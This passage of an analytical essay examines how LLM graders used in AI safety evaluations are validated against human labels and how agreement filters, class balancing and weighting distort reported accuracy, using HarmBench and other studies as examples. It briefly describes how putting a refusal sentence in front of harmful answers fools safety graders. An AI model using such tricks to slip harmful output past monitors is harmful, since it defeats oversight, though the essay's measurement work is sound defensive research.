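More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for comparing the safety of responses, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

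Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers to items with doubtful reference labels. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels for the ten-judge panel and found that the correlation hardly changed. Random labelling mistakes are therefore an unlikely explanation, but labels that reflect one side of a lasting disagreement could still be one.

An LLM panel also gives a poor estimate of how people's opinions divide. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of 32 models with large samples of human labels on three language-inference tasks. The panel approximated the full human distribution only as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels per item would. Adding similar models without limit would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models' shared errors do not average out. A developer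 who wants to know which items people contest would therefore learn about as much from four human labels per item as from any number of such models.

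## Whether the same selection affects graders in AI safety evaluations

In nine safety evaluations published between 2024 and 2026, researchers either kept contested items in the grader's main score or used a single rater and so could not tell which items were contested. The nine are not a random sample of the field. Agreement filters still appear in this work, though less obviously, in the choice of test prompts and in the extra scores that some researchers report beside the main one.

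Two of the teams used a majority vote. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests for testing whether attackers can get an AI model to comply. A fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 2 classifies each response by whether it carried out the request, and the attack success rate is the share that did. *HarmBench* does not report how many people labelled each response in its validation sample, but Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found three human labels for each in the released data. For *Membrane* (2026), a defence for LLM agents, the second team wrote harmless counterparts to HarmBench's requests and had three people rate 100 of them.

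Two teams resolved the disagreements among their annotators. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests web agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on websites) against malicious instructions planted in the material they read. Its annotators discussed each run they disagreed on until they agreed. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested a way of training models to refuse harmful requests. Two of them labelled 200 responses, and the team adjudicated the differences.

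Two more papers compared the grader with each of two raters separately. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) measured whether an instruction to maximise profit leads models to dismiss warning signs about safety. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examined whether models refuse to help users get around unjust or absurd rules.

The other three papers relied on one rater for their main figure. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) sorted responses into six types, such as refusal and safe help. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) tested how models handle quoted or embedded commands. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, which studied how models respond when users disagree with them, had a second expert rate part of its sample.

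| Evaluation | Sample for checking the grader | Raters per item | Contested items | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | About 600 responses, half of them flagged by the grader | 3 | Majority vote | 93.2% agreement |
| *Membrane* | 100 of 320 harmless requests, stratified | 3 | Majority vote | 99% agreement |
| *Who Pays the Price?* | 1,584 runs, a random half | At least 2 | Discussion until consensus | 88% to 91% agreement |
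| Kumar and colleagues | 200 responses, half of them flagged by the grader | 2 | Adjudication | 93.0% agreement |
| So | 100 random outputs, balanced across conditions | 2 | Kept, each rater scored separately | 76% and 90% agreement |
| *Blind Refusal* | 200 responses | 2 | Kept for kappa, unclear for some other figures | Kappa of 0.50 to 0.93 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 responses, stratified | 1, with a second for 100 responses | Not identifiable in the main figure | 82.2% agreement |
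| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 105 responses from three models | 1 | Not identifiable | 68.6% agreement |
| Reynolds | 54 outputs from 18 test prompts | 1 | Not identifiable | 67% to 98% agreement |

Few of these teams published enough to show how well the grader did on contested items. The HarmBench appendix has headings for "Annotation instructions" and "Inter-annotator agreement" with nothing under them. Kumar and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 responses they disagreed on. In *Blind Refusal*, the reviewers' consensus matched the grader's label on every response it had labelled free of harm. This is a score on agreed items if "consensus" means the responses on which both reviewers agreed, but not if it means labels that they settled together.

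### Requests that HarmBench left out

HarmBench applied its clearest filter before anyone labelled a response. The researchers reviewed their candidate requests several times and removed or altered "dual-intent" behaviours, meaning those that people might plausibly request for good reasons. One example is writing encryption functions, which both security software and ransomware use.

The reason is sound, because an evaluation should not count an answer as a failure if a developer would want the model to give it. HateCheck leaves out jokes for the same reason. But raters are also likely to split on requests with two plausible purposes, so the 93.2% was measured on a selection that excludes many of the hardest judgements. People who use the classifier on their own requests, including dual-use ones, have no validated figure for those requests.

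The researchers also spent several months refining the labelling criteria, adding rules when a response exposed a gap. Under these rules, which also appear in the classifier's prompt, code with errors still counts as harmful if the model clearly made an attempt, while vague or very short answers do not. Clear rules reduce disagreement without removing any responses. This handles contested responses better than deleting them, although the resulting score measures agreement with these particular rules.

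The released data has three labels per response, so anyone could score the classifier separately on unanimous and split votes. Neither *HarmBench* nor Gao reports that comparison.

### What a filter would have added

The figures So reports are detailed enough to put a lower limit on the effect of keeping only the items where raters agree, although So kept them all. Two people labelled 100 outputs as conservative, neutral or permissive, and agreed on 76. The grader, a panel of three LLMs that decides by majority, matched the first person on 76 of the 100 outputs and the second on 90.

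Let x be the number of agreed outputs on which the grader matched both people. It then matched the first person on 76 − x of the 24 contested outputs and the second on 90 − x. It can't match both people on an output that they labelled differently, so

(76 − x) + (90 − x) ≤ 24

and x must be at least 71. The grader's restricted accuracy was therefore between 71/76, or 93%, and 100%. Over all 100 outputs, it matched a person 83% of the time on average. Reporting only the agreed outputs would have raised the score by at least ten percentage points.

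Some of that increase would come from cleaner labels and some from easier outputs, and the calculation can't separate these effects. It does show how far apart the two scores can be on real safety data with ordinary levels of disagreement.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026) reports both kinds of score. The grader assigned each response four codes: what happened to the model's original claim, whom the model treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it gave.

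| Code | Grader and first expert, 320 responses | Two experts, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the claim | 70.9%, kappa 0.52 | 69.0%, kappa 0.54 |
| Authority | 91.2%, kappa 0.78 | 82.0%, kappa 0.56 |
| Social strategy | 86.9%, kappa 0.72 | 89.0%, kappa 0.69 |
| Support | 79.7%, kappa 0.67 | 70.0%, kappa 0.52 |

On responses where the two experts agreed, the grader matched them 84% to 96% of the time on the last three codes, compared with 80% to 91% in the table. The low end of the range is four points higher on agreed responses and the high end is five points higher, which is close to the usual rise in other LLM data. The comparison is rough because the paper does not give the agreed-item figure for each code and the two scores come from samples of different sizes.

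The grader matched the experts on the outcome of the claim in only 44.9% of the responses on which the experts agreed. This code records whether a model maintains, softens, abandons or replaces its claim. When the researchers merged these options into two, keeping or dropping the claim, the match rate on agreed responses rose to 85.2%. They conclude that the difficult part is judging how far a model has revised its claim.

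That explains the low figure only in part. The experts agreed on 69 of 100 responses, and the grader matched them on 44.9% of those, or 31. Even if it also matched the first expert on all 31 contested responses, it matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100. To reach 70.9% over the full 320, it must have matched the first expert on at least 75% of the other 220. The 100 responses were a stratified subset of the 320, so they should not have been so much harder than the rest. Whatever the cause, an agreement filter would probably have made the grader look worse on this code, as it would have for Llama on the DICES safety conversations.

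### Other reasons a validation score can mislead

Class balancing can make a grader's score a poor guide to its performance even when every contested item stays in the sample. In a May 2026 check, Kumar and colleagues drew 100 responses their grader, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe, because a random sample would have been mostly safe responses. The grader's labels differed from the human labels on 14 responses, and in 13 of those cases it had labelled an unsafe response safe. It was therefore right about 99 of the 100 responses it labelled unsafe and 87 of the 100 it labelled safe.

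Balancing gives researchers enough flagged responses to study, but it changes what the 93% means. On the three main benchmarks, the grader flagged only about 10% of responses from models trained with the team's method. If it were right equally often about flagged and passed responses there, its accuracy would be

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 87% = 88.2%

and its sensitivity would fall from 88% in the balanced sample to 46%, because most of the unsafe responses would be among the many it had passed. The true figures are probably better than that, since a well-trained model produces many plain refusals that are easy to pass. But the 93% cannot settle the matter.

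The bias from balancing is easier to correct than the bias from an agreement filter. Researchers know how often the grader flags responses in the full data, so they can weight the flagged and unflagged halves of the sample to match. If they have deleted contested responses, they can't learn how the grader would have done on those by weighting the rest.

*Membrane* has a sample with only one class, because the majority of raters judged none of the 100 requests harmful. On 97 of them, no rater saw any harm. The better of two LLM judges agreed with the human verdict on 99%, but a program that always output "harmless" would have scored 100%. The sample serves its purpose of checking that the requests were harmless, but it doesn't measure whether the judge can recognise harm.

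Reynolds's pilot from July 2026 has a small sample and rare labels. Three models each answered 18 test prompts that Reynolds had written, and Reynolds alone labelled the 54 outputs. On safety risk, the grader matched 39 of the 54 labels, or 72.2%. Labelling every output as free of risk would have matched 43, or 79.6%. The grader identified none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds considered risky, even though its prompt described the behaviour expected in each case. A third of the outputs it graded were its own.

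Kappa for safety risk was 0.14. Reynolds calculated a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.33, allowing for the three answers to each prompt being related. The sample is too small to establish how good the grader is in general, but it does show a failure that the match rate would have hidden. Each output had only one rater, so the items could not have been filtered by rater agreement.

HarmBench has a different weakness. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's grading prompts to do well on their validation sample, then had GPT-4 label training data for the classifier over 15 rounds. The classifier's accuracy on the sample rose steadily over those rounds, so the 93.2% may be somewhat higher than its accuracy on new responses of the same kind.

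Gao reran a compressed version of the classifier on 596 of the released responses, and it agreed with the majority of raters on 90.1%. Its labels matched the stored ones on 98.7% of responses, so compression can account for at most about eight extra errors. The two papers differ by about 18 errors, and neither paper explains the rest.

### Why contested responses may matter more in safety work

No one has measured whether agreement filters inflate scores more in safety evaluations than elsewhere. There is a good argument, and some evidence for parts of it, that they do more damage there, because the responses that people find hard to label often determine the result. In the running example, the majority vote labels 5% of responses harmful, while raters split on 12%. The grader's labels for that 12% could change the reported harm rate by more than its occasional mistakes on clear refusals.

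One source of such responses is partial compliance, in which a model gives only some of the help requested. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success for the attacker even if the result would not work. In *Who Pays the Price?*, an agent that makes progress towards the attacker's goal without completing a harmful action counts as having resisted. Both rules are reasonable, and each gives raters a definite answer. But the same half-finished attempt could raise the attack success rate under the first rule and lower it under the second.

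LLM graders may handle the middle category badly. Reynolds also had each output labelled as a full success, partial success or failure at its assigned task. These labels measure task success rather than harm, but the distinction is similar. Reynolds ran three LLM graders, each with and without the description of the expected behaviour. None of the six combinations identified more than two of the 11 partial successes. The combination with the highest overall agreement, 77.8%, never used the partial label.

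Hedged refusals cause similar trouble. In Reynolds's pilot, one model declined to reveal a secret code and then repeated it while explaining why. Raters would disagree about that answer if some looked only at the refusal and others checked whether the code leaked. Gao misled several LLM graders by putting a refusal sentence in front of harmful responses. Two people then labelled 80 of the altered responses that had fooled a grader. They disagreed on five, and a further review found all five harmful. In two of those cases, the opening refusal had also misled the person who got it wrong. An agreement filter would remove such cases from a validation sample, even though they show a weakness that people and graders share.

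A grader built with this problem in mind can do well. HarmBench includes a test set made by getting a model to begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. The HarmBench classifier was right on 96% of these cases, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, was right on 51%.

A third group consists of answers that decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. Gupta and Tanwisuth reported in November 2026 that their grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with one human rater on 35 of the 38 responses that the rater called compliance, 18 of 21 refusals and 14 of 15 requests for clarification. It agreed on only 5 of the 27 responses that the rater called safe help, labelling 15 of the others compliance and 6 refusal. Its agreement rate was 91% on the first three types together and 69% on all 105 responses.

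This result does not measure the effect of an agreement filter, because there was only one rater. When the researchers reread the 15 responses that the grader had called compliance, they found no visible refusal or limit in seven of them, so the rater may have used the safe-help label too freely and the grader may have been right about them. This uncertainty suggests that a second rater would often have disagreed with the first. If a team then dropped the contested responses, it would lose much of the evidence about safe help and keep the types of response on which the grader did well.

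So's experiment shows that an evaluation's whole result can depend on ambiguous cases. Models read company documents containing a possible safety problem and a reassuring comment from an expert. Telling the models to maximise profit increased the share of judgements that dismissed the problem by 6.8 percentage points. On clear dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, every model raised the alarm with or without that instruction. If So had checked the grader only on clear dangers, the check would have covered only cases where the instruction had no effect. However, answers about ambiguous documents can still be easy to label, and So's two raters agreed on about three-quarters of the answers.

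Agreement also depends on what the grader is judging. In *Blind Refusal*, the grader's kappa with the two reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 for whether a model had helped, deflected or refused, but only 0.56 and 0.50 for whether the answer was harmful, because the grader found harm more often than the reviewers did. Validating only the first label would have shown little about how well the grader judged harm.

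For some safety questions, a score on agreed items is the right one to use. If the concern is that a model will give complete instructions for a weapon, raters will probably agree on which responses do so, and the developer needs to know whether the grader catches them.

### Why a validated figure does not carry over between models

Developers usually validate a grader once and then use it on many models. Suppose it matches human labels on 95% of agreed responses and 65% of contested ones. One model either refuses outright or answers in full, and raters split on 10% of its responses. The grader's accuracy on that model is

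0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 65% = 92%

Another model hedges and gives partial answers, and raters split on 40% of its responses. The grader's accuracy is then

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 65% = 83%

The same grader is 95% accurate on agreed responses for both models. A developer who reports only that figure can't tell from it that the grader makes more than twice as many mistakes on the second model. These numbers are illustrative. None of the nine evaluations reports accuracy on contested responses for each model, and in practice the 95% and 65% could differ between models.

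There is some measured evidence that error rates differ between sets of responses. Gao's figures imply that about 326 of the 596 HarmBench responses were harmless and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of those, or 16%. Yet HarmBench reports an attack success rate of only 5.9% for one model that the researchers had trained to resist attacks. Wrongly flagging 16% of that model's harmless responses would have put the reported rate well above 5.9% even if the model had never complied. Requests for copyrighted text are scored by a separate method, but there are too few of them to explain the difference.

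The classifier must therefore raise far fewer false alarms on that model than on the validation sample. A likely reason is that the model mostly gives plain refusals. The researchers also chose half the validation sample from responses that the classifier had flagged, which would have overrepresented its false alarms. Either way, the error rate from the validation sample does not apply to this model.

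The check by Gupta and Tanwisuth covered responses from Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. They acknowledge that it does not directly validate the labels for the ten open-weight models also in their evaluation. Agreement on those models could be very different if their mix of response types differs. If the grader's match rate for each type stayed the same, it would agree with the rater on 85% of responses from a model that complied 90% of the time and gave safe help the rest of the time, but on 55% from a model that did each half the time.

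Differences of this kind can also affect a comparison between two training methods. Kumar and colleagues found that their method reduced the average harmful response rate from 23.5% to 9.9%, a gap of 13.6 points. They argue that the true improvement is, if anything, larger, because the grader misses harmful responses and the standard method produces more of them. This holds if the grader misses the same share of harmful responses from both sets of models. If instead 13% of the responses it passes are harmful for both sets, as in the validation sample, the gap shrinks to about 12 points, because the models trained with the new method have more passed responses and therefore more missed harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues don't break down the 13 misses by training method, so readers can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

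Repeating an evaluation with a different LLM grader does not solve this problem. Huang and colleagues used one grader to score 26 chatbots on harmful social behaviour and found violation rates from 13.8% to 67.3%. The ranking hardly changed when they replaced the grader with either of two other LLMs. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one grader's quirks, but LLM graders tend to make the same mistakes, so it does not show that the graders are equally accurate on every chatbot.

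Spreading a validation sample over many models gives a better estimate of the grader's average accuracy, but it may leave too few responses from each model to check the grader on that model. The 320 responses in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* came from 14 models, or about 23 each. The share of responses that the grader labelled as abandoning the model's original claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B. At GPT-5.2's rate, 23 responses would usually contain no abandoned claims, so they could not show whether the grader recognises them in that model.

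## Correcting the reported accuracy

If researchers deleted the contested items and reported only the score on the rest, readers can calculate upper and lower limits on the full-sample accuracy but can't estimate it. If the researchers kept the contested items, about a hundred extra labels may be enough for a good estimate. A new study can avoid the problem by sampling properly from the start.

### When only the score on agreed items is known

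In the first part of MNLI, the set of sentence pairs that Elangovan and colleagues regrouped, all five people agreed on 58% of items, and Claude 3 Sonnet matched them on 89% of those. Suppose the researchers had published only these two numbers. Sonnet's matches on agreed items make up 0.58 × 0.89, or 52%, of the whole sample. It could have matched none of the contested items or all of them. With q for the agreed share, A₁ for restricted accuracy and A for full-sample accuracy, the limits are

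qA₁ ≤ A ≤ qA₁ + (1 − q)

which gives 52% to 94%. The true figure was 82%.

The econometrician Charles Manski proposed this way of handling missing data in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The width of the range always equals the share of missing outcomes, here 42 percentage points. Labelling more agreed items would not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from items that nobody scored. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same kind of limits to partly checked model outputs. It distinguishes these limits from confidence intervals because confidence intervals shrink as the sample grows.

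*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case limits on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative. Two assumptions narrow the range. If contested items are no easier for the grader than agreed ones, full-sample accuracy can't exceed 89%. If the grader also does at least as well as chance on contested items, it matches at least a third of them, since MNLI has three labels. The lower limit is then 0.52 + 0.42 / 3, or 66%.

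| | MNLI, first part | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed share | 58% | 88% |
| Restricted accuracy | 89% | 97.5% |
| Limits without assumptions | 52% to 94% | 85.8% to 97.8% |
| Limits with both assumptions | 66% to 89% | 91.8% to 97.5% |
| Actual full-sample accuracy | 82% | 93% |

In the running example the limits are useful even without assumptions, because raters split on only 12% of the responses.

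Both assumptions can be wrong. On the chatbot safety conversations in DICES, Llama matched people on 34% of the conversations with the most agreement but on 39% of all conversations. Assuming that contested items are no easier than agreed ones would have set an upper limit of 34%, below the true 39%. A grader can also do worse than chance on contested items if it is much stricter than the raters about borderline cases.

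Some papers report neither the agreed share nor the number of deleted items, but readers can sometimes recover the share from the raters' percent agreement. With two raters, percent agreement is the agreed share. With three raters and two labels, a split item always has one matching pair out of three, so

contested share = 1.5 × (1 − average pairwise agreement)

Three raters who agree pairwise 92% of the time split on 12% of items. This calculation works only if the researchers measured agreement before deleting any items.

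### Auditing the contested items

If the researchers kept the contested items and the original votes, they can run the grader on those items and score it against the majority vote without collecting new labels. A three-to-two majority is a weak reference, though, so they may prefer to have an expert or a larger panel relabel some of the items, using one of the standards for contested items described earlier.

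Suppose they draw 100 of the contested MNLI items at random, relabel them, and find that the grader is right on 70. The estimate of full-sample accuracy is

0.58 × 0.89 + 0.42 × 0.70 = 0.81

The standard error of the 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Contested items are 42% of the sample, so the audit contributes 0.42 × 4.6, or 1.9 points, to the standard error of the overall estimate. If the score on agreed items is precise, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 85%. This interval is about eight points wide with 100 labels, whereas the limits without assumptions were 42 points apart.

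Using the same 100 labels on a random sample of all the items would give a standard error of 3.9 points, about twice the audit's, because more than half of the labels would go to agreed items that already have a score. Halving the audit's standard error to about one point would take roughly 370 relabelled items.

The audited items have to be a random sample of the contested ones. Auditing only the items on which the grader and the majority of raters differ would miss the mistakes they share. The people who relabel the items should not see the grader's answer.

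### Sampling for a new study

For a new study, the simplest method is to draw items at random, have people label them and keep them all. The grader's match rate on that sample then estimates its full-sample accuracy without correction. But a random sample may contain few contested items. If 12% of items are contested, a sample of 200 will contain about 24, too few to estimate the grader's accuracy on them precisely.

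Developers can't select contested items directly, because they don't know which ones people will disagree on until people have labelled them. They can oversample items that are likely to be contested, such as those on which two LLM graders disagree, since *CulturalRiddles* found that people disagree about these far more often. The developer records each item's probability of selection and weights the item by the inverse of that probability:

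estimated accuracy = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of items in the population, and πᵢ is the probability that item i entered the sample. The value cᵢ is 1 if the grader matched the reference label and 0 otherwise. The sum is over the sampled items.

For example, suppose two LLM graders disagree on 5,000 of the chatbot's 50,000 responses. The developer has people label 500 of those and 500 of the other 45,000.

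| Do the two LLM graders agree? | Responses | Labelled | Weight of each | Grader correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 350 (70%) |
| Yes | 45,000 | 500 | 90 | 475 (95%) |

The raw match rate is 825 / 1,000, or 82.5%, which is too low because half of the sample comes from the harder tenth of the population. The weighted estimate is (350 × 10 + 475 × 90) / 50,000, or 92.5%.

Oversampling hard items makes the estimate for those items more precise, but not necessarily the overall estimate. The 70% in the example has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with about 4.6 if the developer had drawn all 1,000 items at random. But the standard error of the 92.5% is 0.90 points, slightly more than the 0.83 from a simple random sample, because fewer labels went to the group that contains 90% of the responses. The best split for the overall estimate would be about 190 labels for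 the hard items and 810 for the rest, with a standard error of 0.77.

That split would need about 16% fewer labels than a simple random sample for the same precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar reduction in a related problem, where researchers combine LLM ratings of every item with human reviews of some. Varying the rate of human review between two groups reduced the number of reviews by up to 12.9%, but the reduction was that large only when the LLM predicted human ratings very well in one group and badly in the other.

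### How much stratified sampling can save

Grouping items before sampling saves much more human labeling when the groups separate the grader's right answers from its wrong ones. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, ECIR 2026) tests several groupings. Three LLMs graded how relevant documents were to search queries, and the researchers measured the LLMs' average error on a scale of three or four grades. The documents already had human labels, so the researchers could simulate validation by drawing one item at a time, in proportion to the size of each group, until the 95% margin of error fell to 0.05.

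The most useful single feature for grouping was the label the LLM had given. It predicted the LLM's mistakes better than the LLM's probability for that label did in all nine combinations of model and collection. Grouping by label reduced the number of human labels needed by 12% to 76%. The largest reduction was for Llama 3.1 8B on one collection, where 246 labels were enough instead of 1,045. Adding the LLM's probability for its label reduced the number by up to 86%, but that was with the best of the seven numbers of groups the researchers tried, and a team validating a new grader would not know in advance which number to choose.

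The method was less reliable for kappa. The available formula works only when the groups are the grader's own labels, and on one collection it often required more human labels than random sampling. For Mistral 7B, using one group per label raised the number of human labels needed from 1,298 to 1,782. The LLMs had marked over 85% of the documents in that collection irrelevant, a degree of imbalance that is also common in safety data, so nearly all items fell into one group.

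Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied weighting to a safety evaluation in *MUSE*, a platform for testing whether repeated attacks can get AI models to give harmful help. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, sorts each response into one of five types, including full compliance and partial compliance. The researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels on 140 responses, including 50 that the judge had labelled full compliance and 50 it had labelled partial compliance. Both types are much rarer in the full data, so the researchers reweighted the results to match how often the judge used each label there.

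For whether a response fully complied, reweighting raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.67 and gave an accuracy of 98%. But people agreed with only 58% of the judge's "full compliance" labels, and reweighting cannot change that figure because all of those responses have the same weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining uncertainty is mainly about whether compliance was full or partial, a distinction on which two people also agreed only moderately (kappa 0.56).

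The 98% is only slightly above the roughly 97% that a program would score if it never used the full compliance label. Together, the 98%, the kappa and the 58% imply that people would give that label to only about 2.6% of responses. The same figures imply that the judge's sensitivity falls from 94% in the sample to about 80% in the full data, because each full compliance it missed represents many more responses than each one it caught. Weighting gives a fairer overall score, but readers still need sensitivity and specificity, calculated with the same weights, to interpret it.

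### Why reweighting agreed items is not enough

Inverse-probability weighting cannot make up for deleted contested items by giving more weight to some of the agreed ones. A contested item had no chance of entering the scored sample, so its weight would be 1/0. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) addresses the same problem in estimating how well a new decision rule would work from records of an old one. Where the old rule never took an action, the records contain no results to weight, so the paper uses bounds like Manski's.

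The team could instead weight agreed items by topic or length, so that the mix resembles the full sample. That works only if contested and agreed items of the same topic and length are equally hard for the grader. In the earlier example of 20,000 responses, half easy and half hard, the grader's true accuracy was 81.5%, but it scored 84.0% on the responses where two people agreed. If the developer could tell the easy half from the hard half, this condition would hold, and weighting the halves equally would give a score of 79.2%, the average of 98.0% and 60.3%. This removes the inflation but leaves the score slightly too low, because some of the agreed labels are wrong. In real data, nobody knows exactly what makes an item hard, and two items of the same topic and length can differ greatly in difficulty.

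Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis only for some patients, usually those who tested positive, because confirming procedures such as biopsies are invasive or expensive. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy using only the confirmed patients, the result is biased. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this "verification bias" in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

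*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a standard correction from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. Among patients who tested positive, researchers calculate what share of those whose disease status was confirmed have the disease, then apply that share to the rest. They do the same for patients who tested negative. They can then calculate sensitivity and specificity as if every patient's disease status had been confirmed.

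*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the correction to a test that looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Of 900 patients, only 88 had a biopsy. The counts below follow from the rates the paper reports.

| Test result | Patients with a biopsy | Cancers found | All patients | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
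| Positive | 37 | 26 (70%) | 67 | 47 |
| Negative | 51 | 7 (14%) | 833 | 114 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the test caught 26 of 33 cancers, a sensitivity of 79%. The corrected estimate is that it caught about 47 of 161, or 29%. Doctors had biopsied more than half of the patients with positive tests but only 6% of those with negative tests, so most of the missed cancers were absent from the original calculation. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of a biopsy gives the same 29%.

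The corrected figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13% to 45%, because it depends on only seven known missed cancers. One more or one fewer would change it by about three percentage points. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation study of this problem in datasets with few missed cases. A safety team that has found only a handful of missed harmful responses would face the same uncertainty.

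The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy were a random sample. Doctors may instead have chosen patients with negative tests who had other signs of cancer. The remaining 782 patients with negative tests would then have fewer cancers than the correction assumes, and the true sensitivity would be above 29%. Later methods can account for recorded symptoms and other patient data, but de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test from the available data whether unrecorded information also affected the choice.

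The method works for LLM grading when people check a random share of the responses the grader flagged and a smaller random share of those it passed. It does not work for an agreement filter, because the filter selects items by how people voted, and those votes reflect how hard the items are. In the running example, the correction would assume that, among responses with the same grader label, the grader is right as often about contested responses as about agreed ones. It would therefore apply match rates from the easier responses to the 120 missing ones and leave most of the inflation in place.

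### Reporting accuracy together with coverage

Researchers can also leave the score as it is and narrow the claim. For example, they can accurately report that the grader matched people on 97.5% of the responses on which all three raters agreed, and add that these were 88% of the sample. Similarly, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a stratified sample, with roughly equal numbers from each level of its judges' scores, and notes that its agreement figures describe that sample and not the benchmark's output as a whole.

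A narrower claim is of limited use to a developer who has to grade all 50,000 responses. The other 49,000 have no human votes, so the developer can't tell which of them the 97.5% applies to. The developer needs a rule that works without human labels.

Selective evaluation provides such a rule, based on the grader's own confidence. The grader decides the items on which its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to people or to a stronger model. Developers then report the grader's accuracy on the items it decided and its coverage, which is the share of all items it decided.

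*Trust or Escalate* (2025) sets the confidence threshold so that the grader's agreement with people stays above a chosen target. Using a small set of items with human labels, it starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper confidence limit for how often the grader disagrees with people on the items the grader would decide, and it stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate. To measure confidence, it shows the grader examples of different annotators' past choices, has the grader answer as each annotator would, and averages the results. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree.

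The paper tested the method on pairs of summaries, using three graders in sequence. Mistral 7B passed its low-confidence items to GPT-3.5, which passed its own low-confidence items to GPT-4 Turbo.

| Target agreement with people | Agreement achieved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

These models are old, and better graders should cover more items at each target. The table still shows why researchers should report coverage alongside accuracy, since they could report either 72% or 96% accuracy for the same system.

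The guarantee holds only if the items used to set the threshold resemble those the grader will grade later. If developers drop contested items from that set, they will underestimate how often the grader disagrees with people and set the threshold too leniently. *Trust or Escalate* compared its confidence measures on pairs without ties, so those comparisons provide little evidence about how the measures behave when people see no clear winner.

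Confidence is also an imperfect sign of whether people would agree. The abstentions in *Trust or Escalate* closely matched what people considered subjective. But Rao and Callison-Burch examined confident errors from Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities without explanations, and found that most were on items that had divided the raters. A confidence threshold would have let those errors through.

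The threshold can also work for some tasks and fail for others. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 4,850 items from three benchmarks. Jev was at least 90% confident on 77% of the items and was right on 94.7% of those, compared with 67.7% of the rest. Sending the rest to GPT-6 Astra raised accuracy on them only to 75.0%. On free-form answers with no reference text, Jev was right only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence there was no better than chance at separating its right judgments from its wrong ones.

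People will also disagree about some of the uncertain items sent to them, so a developer needs several people to rate each uncertain item and a rule for handling disagreements. If the developer leaves these items out of the final harm rate, the rate covers only part of the chatbot's output, and the grader's remaining errors still distort it. The next section describes the separate correction needed for those errors.

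### What agreed items are good for

When several people give the same label and the grader gives another, the grader is probably wrong, so items where raters agree are good for finding the kinds of mistakes the grader makes. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, used them this way for an LLM judge that checked facts in meeting summaries. For each fact, the judge decided whether the summary had captured it (completeness), whether the transcript supported it (faithfulness) or whether it was worth recording (conciseness). Two people relabelled 741 of these decisions.

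When the two human raters agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too generous in 84 cases and too strict in nine. On each of the three questions, between 87% and 94% of these errors were too generous. Sood and colleagues conclude that the judge's absolute scores are upper bounds, but that comparisons between summarisation systems are unaffected because the same judge graded all of them. The second conclusion is less certain, since the judge might be more generous to some systems than to others.

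The worst-case reasoning used earlier can test whether the contested facts could reverse the first conclusion. For faithfulness, the judge made 32 generous errors and two strict ones on agreed facts, a surplus of 30 generous errors. The two human raters disagreed on about 19 facts. Even if the judge had been too strict on all of them, its score on the sample would still have been too high. The same holds for conciseness, with a surplus of 29 and about 21 contested facts. For completeness, the surplus is 16 and about 23 facts were contested, so the conclusion depends on how the judge treated them. These counts come from a sample stratified by the judge's labels, so the balance could differ in the full data.

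### What a validation report should contain

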